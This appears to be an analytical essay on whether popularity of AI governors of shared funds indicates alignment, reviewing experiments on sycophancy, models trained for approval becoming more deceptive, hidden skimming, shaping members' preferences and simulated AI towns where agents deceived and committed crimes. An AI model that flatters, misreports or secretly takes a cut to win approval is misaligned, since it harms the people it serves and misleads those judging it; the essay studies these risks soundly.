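where Y is the resources available, B is the voters' average understanding, and ε measures how strongly quality responds to understanding. If ε is 0.5, doubling the average raises quality by about 41%. Only the average matters for how hard the candidates try, so informing people who know very little is as useful as giving the same amount of extra understanding to people who already know a lot.

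The model assumes that everybody benefits from the same improvement. In the Erfurt evidence, an experimenter reported earnings truthfully. A skimming governor takes a much smaller share of earnings than the workers lost, and if it also wrote the accounts, its members might need someone independent to find the missing tokens.

### Choosing a warm partner

People might also choose a governor for how it seems to feel about them. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play a simple game with AI partners and asked which partners they preferred. Two players move around a small room where coins of two colours appear. In the original scoring, a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

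The researchers trained a selfish partner, which was rewarded only for its own score, and a prosocial partner, which was also rewarded for the other player's. They made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones. In the first study, 101 people played with all four. They rated how warm and competent each partner seemed, and said which ones they preferred.

As the researchers expected, participants preferred partners that seemed warm. Unexpectedly, they also tended to prefer partners that seemed less competent. This may be partly because a clumsy selfish partner steals fewer coins than a skilful one, and participants did prefer the clumsy one. But they still preferred partners that seemed less competent when the researchers took players' scores into account. A second study, which had 99 participants and used scoring in which nobody could lose points, had the same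 result.

A third study gave people a real choice instead of a question. Each of 301 people played one round with a partner and then decided whether to play the next with that partner or alone. Warmth mattered about as much as before, but competence made no significant difference. The preference for incompetent partners therefore appeared only in what people said, which makes it weak evidence of how they would choose a governor.

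The finding about warmth is more important, because people's impressions predicted their choices better than the points they had earned. The impressions were fairly accurate, so this is less worrying than it looks for anyone who wants to use choices as a measure of service. The partners that seemed warm were the ones the researchers had built to care about the other player. They couldn't talk, so participants had to judge them by what they did with the coins.

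This experiment thus gives some support to the view that people choose well. But its partners could not appear kinder than they were, and nobody had trained them to be chosen. A governor that writes messages to its members has many more ways to seem warm.

### Training a system to be chosen

Suppose a governor's popularity is the sum of how well it serves people and how much it appeals to them for other reasons, and that the two vary independently across governors, each along a bell curve. If both have the same standard deviation, then on average half of a governor's lead in popularity comes from better service. If the standard deviation of appeal is three times that of service, the average share falls to a tenth, because service's share of the total variance is 1 ÷ (1 + 3²).

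Competition for members can make this worse. A developer who trains a governor to be chosen rewards anything that attracts people, and appeal may be easier to improve than service. If members value friendly messages as much as 4 extra tokens a round, they will choose a skimming governor that sends such messages over an honest one that doesn't, even though they earn 3.2 fewer tokens under it.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience and then checked whether the models had become less honest. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The audience was 20 invented people played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini.

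For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and the audience members commented on each and picked one. The researchers then trained the model to produce messages like the one most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards the researchers used GPT-4o to check the trained and untrained models' messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content.

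According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. In social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. But the pairs for sales and elections combine results from different training runs, and the figures for harm are relative increases, mostly from a low starting point. The table below uses only the text-feedback runs, so each gain is paired with the harm that came with it. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the untrained one.

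| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
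| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou told the models to be truthful, but harmful content still increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons they report. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but sold barely any more of them. Training for approval usually made these models less honest, but dishonesty doesn't seem to have been the main reason they won. Even after training, more than nine in ten messages contained no detected falsehood.

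The audience was artificial, so the researchers checked one result with people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama and one from the untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants picked the trained model's description 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%.

This is one of the few results from which we can calculate something like a likelihood ratio. The more honest system won 43.8% of the comparisons and the less honest one 56.2%, a ratio of 0.78, so being chosen was weak evidence against honesty in this contest. But the difference in honesty was very small, about three extra misleading descriptions per thousand, and participants couldn't try the products.

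The governor in Democratic AI also learned to win votes, but it could influence voters only by dividing coins that everyone could count. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* had only words, and their audience could not check whether what they said was accurate. A commercial AI governor would probably both make payments and explain them, and its popularity would be better evidence of alignment if members judged it by the payments rather than the explanations.

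### Flattery

An AI system is sycophantic if it agrees with people too readily or praises them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on questions from people seeking personal advice. The models endorsed what people had done about 50% more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts by people whom other members of an internet forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models answered that the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

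The researchers then measured how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot considered themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

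These participants said that they would return, but nobody observed whether they did. In the live experiment, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would avoid such an adviser even if they did not want flattery. The experiment with imagined conflicts weakens this objection, because the critical answer there agreed with the forum's verdict and people still preferred the flattering one by similar margins.

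Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In the published version, the 11 models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The original tests ran from March to August 2025 on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Companies have since released several newer generations, which may flatter people more or less than these did, but the finding that people like flattery depends less on which model is tested.

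There seems to be a limit to how much flattery people will accept, since the GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in April 2025 had drawn public complaints for flattering users. But the pressure towards flattery remains because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, developers train models on users' immediate reactions and have little reason to discourage behaviour that users like.

The complaints were effective, but they concerned an extreme case. Participants liked the flattering answers about imagined conflicts, which came from a version of GPT-4o from before the update that caused the outcry. Similarly, the Minecraft workers accepted the AI manager that paid 40% less but not the one that paid 60% less. In both cases people objected to something blatant and accepted a milder form of it. A governor that aimed only to keep its members could stay just below the level at which they object.

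People might come to like flattery less with experience, for example if they follow bad advice and lose a friend, but the experiments were too short to show this. Disclosing the flattery might also help. Cheng and colleagues expect that people would like it less if they recognised it, but they leave that for later work. Their participants did not recognise it unaided, since they described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

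### Rivals that could expose a cheat

If fund A's governor takes a secret cut, fund B's governor could attract A's members by telling them. This is the most hopeful reply to the evidence so far, because ordinary members don't have to investigate anything and only need to listen to a rival governor that gains from informing them. But B's governor must be able to see the cut and prove it, and must not be taking a similar cut itself. If members can't tell a true accusation from a false one, a dishonest governor can accuse an honest one just as easily.

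Collina and colleagues' guarantee about competing AI providers assumes that the user already knows what each provider is worth to her, so it doesn't settle the question. In the studies of flattery, pay cuts and persuasive messages, no rival had a chance to expose anything, so those studies don't show how well exposure by rivals would work with people.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) examines a related question in an economy run by AI agents. Some agents grow barley and others grow hops, and each must trade with a grower of the other crop to make beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expanding its farm. Agents that invest more take over more farms, so selfish agents gradually replace generous ones.

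Suppose that generous agents give away half of their beer, selfish ones give away none, and everybody trades with everybody. A selfish agent then invests twice as much as a generous one. If selfish agents run one farm in ten at the start, they will take over about 18% of the farms that become available.

Generous agents can defend themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones. Let p be the share of farms that are generous and also refuse such trades. With random matching, a generous agent finds an acceptable partner with probability p and invests half of its beer, which comes to 0.5p on average. A selfish agent can trade only with other selfish agents, so it invests 1 − p. The generous agents grow faster if

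0.5p > 1 − p, or p > 2/3

When 90% of farms are generous, each generous agent invests 4.5 times as much as a selfish one. When half are generous, a selfish agent invests twice as much as a generous one. The ratio would be the same if everybody traded with everybody, so refusing to trade makes no difference. When fewer than half are generous, the refusals make the generous agents decline faster.

Chassang found a similar pattern when language models ran the farms according to short written constitutions, which they could revise after each round. Simple generosity disappeared quickly. Generosity lasted longer when agents refused to trade with selfish ones, but it eventually collapsed. The constitution that lasted longest required agents to share with humans and to shun selfish partners only while agents like themselves formed a large enough majority.

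This depends on agents being able to read each other's constitutions before they trade, since otherwise a selfish agent could claim to be generous. Agents with that information can punish a selfish rival that humans would never have caught. The simulations involved no human choosers, but they suggest that AI governors could discipline one another if their rules were open to inspection and most of them were honest from the start. If most governors were already skimming, the honest ones could do little to discipline them.

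### Costs to outsiders

The humans in the farming economy depended on it but had no part in its decisions. People outside a governor's group can be in the same position, and the members may then choose a harmful governor knowing fully what it does.

Suppose nine of the twelve players are in fund A and three are in fund B, and everyone cooperates and earns 32 tokens. A's governor then finds a way to take 6 tokens a round from each member of B and divides the 18 tokens among its own members. A's members now earn 34 each, and B's members earn 26.

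If B's members can move, they will join A. With nobody left to rob, all twelve will earn 32 tokens again. The harm will have stopped, but A's governor will have won every member without serving anybody better than before. If B's members can't join, because A can't accept them or because they live somewhere else or haven't been born yet, A's members will go on earning 34 tokens. They would be worse off under an honest governor, so understanding the situation better would make them less likely to leave.

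Cheng and colleagues' study of flattery gives a small example of how one person's choice of chatbot can harm someone who had no say in it. People who came away from a chatbot convinced they were right were less likely to apologise to the other person in the quarrel. The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

The three replies are much weaker here. With more experience, A's members learn how profitable their governor is. Disclosure makes a difference only if they care about the people in B enough to give up 2 tokens a round, and none of these experiments measured whether they would. B's governor has every reason to complain, but it would have to complain to someone with authority over both funds rather than to A's members. El and Zou make a similar point about companies, which may be held accountable for the harm their AI systems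 do to the public only when a law makes them liable.

### Preferences that a governor has shaped

A governor may also change what its members want. *Constructive Alignment* collects research showing how easily people's preferences change. People tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain. They often persist with a course of action they have invested in when they would do better to stop. The way a question describes the options also affects the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die.

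An AI governor could affect its members in all of these ways without telling them anything false. If it asked them each month whether they were glad to have avoided the chaos in fund B, it would influence their opinion while measuring it. If it gave titles to long-standing members, they might come to see membership as part of who they are. *Constructive Alignment* treats immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values as separate layers of preference that can conflict. Members' choice of governor might express any of these, and a governor chosen for satisfying their immediate wants could work against their lasting values.

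Flattery again provides some evidence that a chatbot can change the judgement by which its user evaluates it. Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot became more confident that they were right, and a person who is confident of being right will naturally think well of an adviser who agrees. But the effect was short-term and concerned people's opinion of one quarrel, so it isn't evidence that a chatbot can change what someone values in life.

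Influence of this kind is not always a sign of misalignment. Schools try to teach children fairness and self-control, and health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. A governor that fined free riders for a year might lead its members to value cooperation more for its own sake, and most of them would probably welcome that change. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that people should be able to endorse such changes on reflection and should have safeguards against manipulation. These conditions are sensible, but the number of people who choose a governor doesn't show whether it meets them.

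Disclosure could help if members learned how a governor was trying to influence them and could object before it succeeded. Afterwards they might no longer see anything to object to. Competition has a similar weakness. If two governors each taught their members to prefer that governor's way of doing things, both would have loyal majorities, and neither governor's criticism would persuade the other's members.

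Experience is the best remedy for misjudging the rules, but it also creates the greatest difficulty. The Valencia participants understood the better rules only after playing under them, so a single vote at the start would have recorded their mistake. Someone who has lived under a governor for years knows far more about its rules than a newcomer does, but the governor has also had years to influence what that person wants.

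## Sorting: whether people choose the rules or the company

A player who leaves fund B for fund A gets a new governor and new companions at the same time. If A's members earn more, A may have better rules or just more generous members. Someone who wants to earn more should move in either case, so we can't infer the reason from the move. This problem remains even if people understand the rules perfectly and no governor has deceived them or shaped what they want.

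### Two funds with the same rules

Suppose funds A and B each have twelve members and the same rules. Both governors share out the multiplied pool equally and do nothing about free riders. Every member has 20 tokens a round. By chance, ten members of A pay in everything and two pay in nothing, while in B two pay in everything and ten pay in nothing.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Members who pay 20 / pay nothing | 10 / 2 | 2 / 10 |
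| A payer earns | 26.7 | 5.3 |
| A free rider earns | 46.7 | 25.3 |
| Average earnings | 30 | 22 |

A's members earn 8 tokens more on average, although their governor does nothing that B's doesn't. Anyone in B would earn more by moving to A. A free rider who moved alone would earn 44.6 tokens instead of 25.3, and a payer would earn 27.1 instead of 5.3. If all twelve moved and nobody changed what they paid, A would have 24 members earning 26 tokens on average, and its governor would have won every member with rules no better than its rival's. If the starting mix of people always decided the contest, aligned and misaligned governors would win equally often, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

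The gap between two funds has two parts:

observed gap = rule effect + composition effect

The rule effect holds the people constant, while the composition effect is the difference that comes from having different people under the same rules. Writing E(rules, people) for average earnings, the split is

E(A's rules, A's people) − E(B's rules, B's people)
= [E(A's rules, A's people) − E(B's rules, A's people)]
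+ [E(B's rules, A's people) − E(B's rules, B's people)]

The first bracket is the rule effect and the second is the composition effect. In the example they are 0 and 8.

Now suppose that A's governor finds a way to make each free rider pay in 10 tokens. A's average rises by 1 to 31, which is 9 more than B's, so the rules account for only 1 token of the gap. The same governor would have raised B's average by 5, from 22 to 27, because B has many more free riders. A governor that attracts people who would have behaved well anyway can therefore look excellent while doing little for them, even though it could do a lot of good elsewhere.

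Nobody can observe the middle term, E(B's rules, A's people), while people move freely, because A's people are in A. Random assignment avoids this problem. If an experimenter assigned the 24 people at random, each fund would have six payers and six free riders on average. Members would earn 29 tokens under the governor that makes free riders pay and 26 under the other, and the difference of 3 would come from the rules. The experimenter would need many pairs of funds, because chance alone would typically make the average earnings in one pair differ by about 1.9 tokens, even if the rules were identical.

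### Measuring the parts

Voting creates the same difficulty as moving, because groups that vote for a rule may contain different people from groups that reject it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) measured how much this matters in *Institutions and Behavior*. They divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four, who played ten rounds in changing pairs. Students got 50 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 60 and the cooperator got 10.

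The students then voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. The computer picked some groups at random, ignored their votes, and decided at random whether to impose the fine. In the other groups, it followed the majority. The researchers could then compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, some because their group had chosen it and others because the computer had.

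In the first round after the vote, 72% of students cooperated in groups that had adopted the fine, compared with 17.5% in groups that had rejected it. Only 4 percentage points of this 55-point difference came from the groups having different members. Supporters of the fine made up 76% of the students where it had passed and 31% where it had failed, but without a fine, supporters cooperated only a little more often than opponents (24% compared with 15%). Even if every supporter had ended up with the fine and every opponent without it, this selection effect would have been only about 9 points by the same calculation.

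The fine itself accounted for 36 points of the increase, judging by how much cooperation rose when the computer imposed it. The other 14 points came from the group having chosen the fine. Among supporters, 82% cooperated if their group had adopted the fine and 58% if the computer had imposed it. Opponents cooperated about 41% of the time in both cases.

Supporters also learn from a successful vote that others agree with them, which might have made them more trusting. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions with 148 students in 2009. They told some groups that at least two members had voted for the fine before the computer imposed it. Supporters in these groups cooperated 62.5% of the time, so the information explained only about a fifth of the effect of choosing.

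Random assignment can thus remove a real effect of choosing along with the composition effect. A governor might get better results from people who chose it than from similar people assigned to it. But this benefit doesn't appear in every experiment. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) confirmed it in the earlier data with a different method, which weights supporters and opponents by their shares of the whole population. They found no such effect in another experiment where participants had to do real work.

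### Sorting among institutions

People who can move have more opportunity to sort themselves than people who vote in fixed groups. *Creating an Efficient Culture of Cooperation* (Fehr and Williams, 2017) measured the effect of this sorting by running two versions of an experiment. In the first, 128 people in Zurich chose among four institutions in each of twenty rounds. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each of another 128 people the path that someone in the first version had taken. If someone in the first version had spent three rounds without punishment and then joined the group with an elected punisher, their counterpart in the second had to do the same. Each institution therefore had as many members in each round as in the first version, but its members had not chosen it.

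Everyone first played five rounds without punishment, which measured their generosity. Among people who could choose their institution, the more generous were the first to join the two popular ones, where members stated how much people should contribute before anyone could be punished. When people were assigned to these two institutions instead, contributions started significantly lower, and for the first three rounds neither institution did better than the one without punishment. After round twelve, the results were indistinguishable whether members had chosen or been assigned.

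The generous early members also influenced the people around them. In the first election, groups that had formed by choice picked their most generous member as punisher 87% of the time, compared with 50% for assigned groups. About 70% of low contributors became high contributors as soon as they chose to move into one of these institutions, compared with roughly 40% of those the researchers moved.

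In this experiment, the rules would eventually have produced high cooperation with almost any members, but sorting produced it sooner. An observer who judged the institutions by the first few rounds would have credited the rules with cooperativeness that the members brought with them. Some of the early advantage may also have come from having a choice, because the two versions differed both in who was grouped together and in whether they had chosen.

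Sorting seems to matter for longer when the institution is weaker. Fehr and Williams compare their results with a 2014 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which members could punish each other but could not state what they expected. When the researchers assigned people to this institution, contributions never rose above 60%. The sanctioning institution in the 2006 migration experiment therefore probably owed part of its success to the people who joined it first.

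### Voting as well as moving

If people move mainly to get better rules, they should move less when they can have those rules at home. Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia tested this in *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, using 50 sessions at the University of Exeter. In each session, the researchers randomly split ten people into two groups of five for thirty rounds. Players could change groups after every round, but they earned more from the pool in their original group. In a group of five or more, the multiplier was 2.25 for original members and 1.9 for people from the other group.

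Each person had 50 tokens a round. Under sanctions, each member paid a fee of 15 tokens and an automatic fine of 80% of any tokens they kept. If all members contributed everything, someone in their home group earned 97.5 tokens and someone away from home earned 80. In a group without sanctions where everybody free rode, members earned 50. A person in such a home group could therefore gain 30 tokens by moving to a fully contributing group with sanctions, but would gain 47.5 if the home group adopted sanctions and everyone there contributed fully.

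Half the sessions used the automatic punishment described earlier, in which only one group had sanctions and most players ended up there. In the other half, each group voted on sanctions every five rounds, starting in round six. With voting, an average of 83% of players were in their home group, compared with 72.7% without it, and by the end 62% voted for sanctions. Some players who had left came back in time to vote. Voting made little difference to contributions, but it raised the earnings of people in the group that would otherwise have emptied.

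These results suggest that many of those who left home in the sessions without voting were looking for better rules. There was also little sign that generous people sorted themselves into the sanctioning group. Players who moved there in the first round had contributed 24.4 tokens on average, compared with 20.2 for those who stayed behind, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Company may have mattered less in Exeter than in Zurich because the Exeter fines were automatic and worked no matter who belonged to the group. In Zurich, the members or somebody they elected had to do the punishing, so a group needed people willing to do it. An AI governor that enforced its own rules would be more like the Exeter institution, and its results might depend less on whom it attracted. Relying on members to report each other would make it more like the Zurich institutions.

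The rules people want can also depend on who can join their group. In *Voting on Sanctioning Institutions in Open and Closed Communities*, Cobo-Reyes, Katz and colleagues had groups of five vote on whether to punish each other or pay for automatic fines. In half of the 20 sessions the groups were open, meaning people could move between them, and in the rest they were closed. In the last three ballots, people whose groups had started with high contributions cast 84% of their votes for punishing each other if groups were closed and 54% if they were open. For people whose groups had started with low contributions, the figures were 33% and 46%.

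People who trust the other members of their group may see no need for a strict governor until strangers can join. A governor that won a vote while the group was closed might therefore lose one after the group opened, even if the governor's rules and the group's members were still the same.

### Simulated towns where the residents were the government

One simulation shows how easy it is to confuse rules with company. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five virtual towns of ten AI agents each for 15 days. The agents had to earn the energy they needed to survive. They could help, rob or attack each other, and propose laws, which passed if 70% of the voters agreed. Emergence AI, the firm that ran the study, gives the number of crimes in each town in its own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

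| Model running the agents | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| A mixture of the four | 3 | 352 |

The simulated towns had no governor apart from their residents, who made the laws by voting. In each of the first four towns, all ten residents ran on the same model, so that model supplied both the government and the entire population. Angelo's (2026) *Fortune* report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, described each simulation as "governed by a different AI", which makes the table look like a comparison of governors alone.

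The towns also started with the same rules, so any differences not due to chance began with the residents. Laws may have increased the differences later, since the Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution and the Grok agents added none, but the residents wrote those laws too. The results don't show how Claude would govern ten people, or how ten Claude agents would behave under laws written by Grok. Comparing governors would have required changing the model that made the laws while keeping the residents the same.

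The mixed town gives some evidence that company affects behaviour. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, and in 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude agents, which had committed no crimes among themselves, committed three in 8,168 actions there. But the mixed town also passed its own laws, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of company.

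Akkil told the magazine Shaastra that an agent that received a hug tended to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in a similar way. If so, one bad neighbour can lead others to commit crimes, and the composition effect is more than the sum of what each resident would have done anyway.

The figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times with broadly similar outcomes, but they make no causal claims about the models. The crime count also leaves out deception, which was most common in the Claude town. The researchers confirmed 18 cases there, nearly all involving agents that begged for credits while claiming to have none.

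Nobody chose to live in any of these towns. A person who picked the Claude town based on this record would be its only resident who wasn't Claude, and the record contains little evidence of how the town would treat that person.

### When sorting is a success

Ignoring the composition effect can be unfair to a good governor. A fine gives free riders a reason to stay away and generous people a reason to come, so the governor is partly responsible for who joins a fund.

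Whether this raises earnings overall depends on how people respond to each other. In the example with identical rules, the 24 members of both funds earned 26 tokens on average, the same as if the generous members had been spread evenly, so A's advantage came entirely at B's expense. But suppose that generous people stop paying unless at least three-quarters of their fund pays. If they are spread evenly, six to a fund, they all stop, and everyone earns 20. If ten of them gather in A, they keep paying, and A's members average 30 while B's still earn 20. The average over both funds rises to 25, and nobody in B earns less than they would under the even spread.

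Sorting also succeeds when people want different things, which is the case Tiebout had in mind. Suppose A's governor monitors every payment and its members earn 32 tokens a round, while B's governor monitors nobody and its members earn 26. Half the population doesn't mind monitoring, and the other half dislikes it as much as losing 12 tokens a round. The first half is better off in A, and the second half is better off in B because A is worth only 20 tokens a round to them.

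If people choose freely, they get an average value of 29 tokens. If an experimenter assigns them at random, those in A get 32 or 20, an average of 26, and those in B get 26. The experimenter would find no average difference between the governors, although everybody has a clear favourite. Both governors could be well aligned with the people who choose them, and there would be no single ranking that their popularity could show. The experimenter would see this only by looking at the two kinds of people separately.

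People who sort themselves by taste may still not get the best available rules. Cobo-Reyes and colleagues describe an experiment by Robbett (2014) in which people moved between communities with different taxes and public services. They sorted themselves well, but many ended up in communities where a different combination of taxes and services would have been better for everyone. When they could also vote on the combination, they corrected this problem.

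Whether company should count therefore depends on what we want to know. Someone deciding which fund to join should consider who else is in it, because they will share the fund with those people. But A's ten generous members won't be part of a new group, so they shouldn't count when deciding whether to put A's governor in charge of it.

### Keeping costly members out

A governor can also improve its results by choosing its members. Suppose a fund has ten members with 20 tokens a round and two with 5. All twelve pay in everything, and the governor shares the pool equally, so each gets 28 tokens.

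If the governor expels the two poorest members, the other ten get 32 tokens each. The two can start their own fund, but it will pay them only 8 each. The ten gain 40 tokens in total and the two lose 40, so total earnings are unchanged. Yet the governor's members now earn more on average and are probably more satisfied, and the governor would look better than a rival that accepted everyone.

Expelling the two poorest members differs from keeping out free riders, who could have contributed and chose not to, because these two contributed everything they had. An aligned governor doesn't shift burdens onto outsiders, so this one became less aligned when it expelled them, even if the other ten members would choose it again.

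The governor can keep people out without openly expelling anyone. An entry fee of 10 tokens would exclude people who have only 5, while looking like a neutral rule. Members' choices would never reveal the harm, because the people harmed would not be members. An observer could find it by counting the earnings of everyone who had wanted to join, including those who couldn't get in.

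## First impressions: how early results and prior attitudes steer the choice

Two governors could have equally good members and still differ in popularity because one started badly. People who try a governor and leave after a poor first round may never learn that it would have served them well. Others may refuse to try it because they dislike the idea of a machine making rules.

An experimenter can remove the effect of prior attitudes by hiding who or what is governing, as in Democratic AI, where players knew the governors only as A and B, but this doesn't remove the effect of a bad first round. A general dislike of machines shouldn't determine which of two AI governors people choose, because it counts equally against both, though it may determine whether they accept an AI governor at all.

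### Why wrongly bad impressions last

People learn about a governor mainly while they live under it. Someone who overestimates a governor stays and is corrected by later results, but someone who underestimates it leaves before seeing results that could correct the mistake. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

Suppose a member knows from long experience what fund B's governor pays on average. Fund A's governor is better, but its results vary from round to round. Its average advantage is half the standard deviation of a single round's result. (The honest governor described earlier paid 3.2 tokens more than the skimming one, so this would be the case if single results had a standard deviation of 6.4 tokens.) The member tries A for n rounds and leaves for good if A's average is below B's. If the results are independent and follow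 a bell curve, the chance of this mistake is

P(leave) = Φ(−0.5 × √n)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its middle. After one round 31% of people leave the better governor, after four rounds 16%, and after nine rounds 7%.

These figures assume that everyone completes the trial. Many more people leave if they can do so after any round and go as soon as A's average so far drops below B's. The table also gives the figures for a new governor that is worse than B's by the same amount.

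| Rounds | Leave the better governor after a fixed trial | Have left the better governor, if free to go after any round | Have left the worse governor, if free to go after any round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 16% | 43% | 93% |
| 9 | 7% | 46% | 98% |

Nearly half of the people who try the better governor leave by the ninth round, most of them after the first. Hardly anyone stays with the worse one. A member's staying for nine rounds is strong evidence that the new governor beats the old one, with a likelihood ratio of about 30. Leaving is much weaker evidence of the opposite, and should lower a 50% prior that the new governor is better only to about 32%. B's governor also gets back many people who would have been better off elsewhere.

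Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that this bias appears even if people only look less often at whatever disappointed them, rather than leaving altogether. In his example, a learner observes two results, then ten more if the first two were above average and only one more if they were below. A learner whose first two results averaged 1 above the true value will typically end up only 0.17 too high, because ten new results dilute the lucky start, while one who began 1 below will typically end up 0.67 too low.

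Denrell gives a formula for the average error. If a learner sees k results at first, then h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, and σ is the standard deviation of a single result, the average error is

−σ√k(h − l) ÷ [√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)]

With the numbers above, this comes to −0.14σ, and about 59% of learners end up with an estimate that is too low. If σ is 6.4 tokens, the average estimate across all learners undervalues the governor by about 0.9 tokens a round.

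Careful reasoning removes only part of the bias. Denrell proves that learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem are right on average, even when they look less often at what disappointed them. But if results and prior beliefs both follow bell curves, more than half of these learners still end up with below-average opinions, offset by a minority with very favourable ones. The bias also reverses if people follow up bad results more than good ones. An inspector who spent extra rounds on every governor that started badly would tend to rate governors too highly.

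*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) applies the same reasoning to how people judge each other. Bad first impressions are more likely to change when two people keep meeting because they work or live near each other. A governor might similarly get a second chance from members who had nowhere else to go.

### What people can see after they leave

The 2006 migration experiment softened this effect because every player saw the average results of both institutions after each round. In the worked example, a member who left fund A after one bad round would still see A's results while in B, and after nine rounds only 7% of people would still think A was worse. An average over several members may also depend less on luck than one person's result. But members can only keep seeing A's results if someone stays in A, because an empty fund has none.

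To test the effect of getting such information before starting, Gürerk gave 72 new students at Erfurt a sheet with the results of earlier groups, who had chosen between an institution with punishment and one with no sanctions. For every round, the sheet listed the average membership, contributions and earnings in both institutions, and the punishment in the one that allowed it. The students then played the same thirty rounds.

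| | Without the history | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the punishment institution in round one | 31.2% | 54.2% |
| Free riders among those who chose it | about 33% | 5.1% |
| Average round in which its earnings overtook the other's | 15.1 | 7.2 |
| Average earnings in both institutions over all rounds | 44.5 tokens | 47.1 tokens |

By the last round, only one of the 72 students was outside the punishment institution, compared with about a tenth of the earlier players. The effect on overall earnings is less certain than the effect on first choices, because the difference in gains from cooperation was not statistically significant.

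The history also attracted generous players and put off free riders, so part of the faster success came from who joined. The students who stayed away were not necessarily wrong, because members of the punishment institution still earned far less in the first round than people outside it (29.2 tokens compared with 44.9 across the two versions). A selfish player did well to let others bear the early costs and join later. Gürerk mentions waiting as a possible reason for the initial reluctance.

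The sheet was accurate, and it came from an experimenter who didn't care which institution won. Users of commercial AI systems rarely have anything like it. They usually see their own results and perhaps other people's reviews, which can have the same bias. Denrell points out that if consumers avoid products with poor reviews and only buyers write reviews, bad reviews last longer than good ones. A governor with a few unhappy early members might go a long time without a new review.

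*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) examined usage records from AI tools that search for scientific papers and write reports on them. Only 10% of first-time users who ran into an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first attempt worked. This fits the idea that early results affect which tools people keep using. The errors weren't randomly assigned, so people with unusual requests may have been both more likely to hit an error and less likely to need the tool again. But that effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

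### Attitudes towards machines

For a decade, the standard evidence that people are unfair to machines has been five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants predicted how well business students had done in their course, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A simple statistical model predicted the same outcomes. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to first see the model's results, a human's results, both or neither. Participants then chose whether to bet on the model or on a human, either themselves or someone else.

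Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the task about students and 90–97% larger in the task about airlines. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better, and even they tended to avoid it. Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while watching a human make larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

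This differs from the hot stove effect, because the participants who saw both had ten or fifteen forecasts from each to compare. They seem to have held the machine to a stricter standard, so more of the same information wouldn't necessarily have helped.

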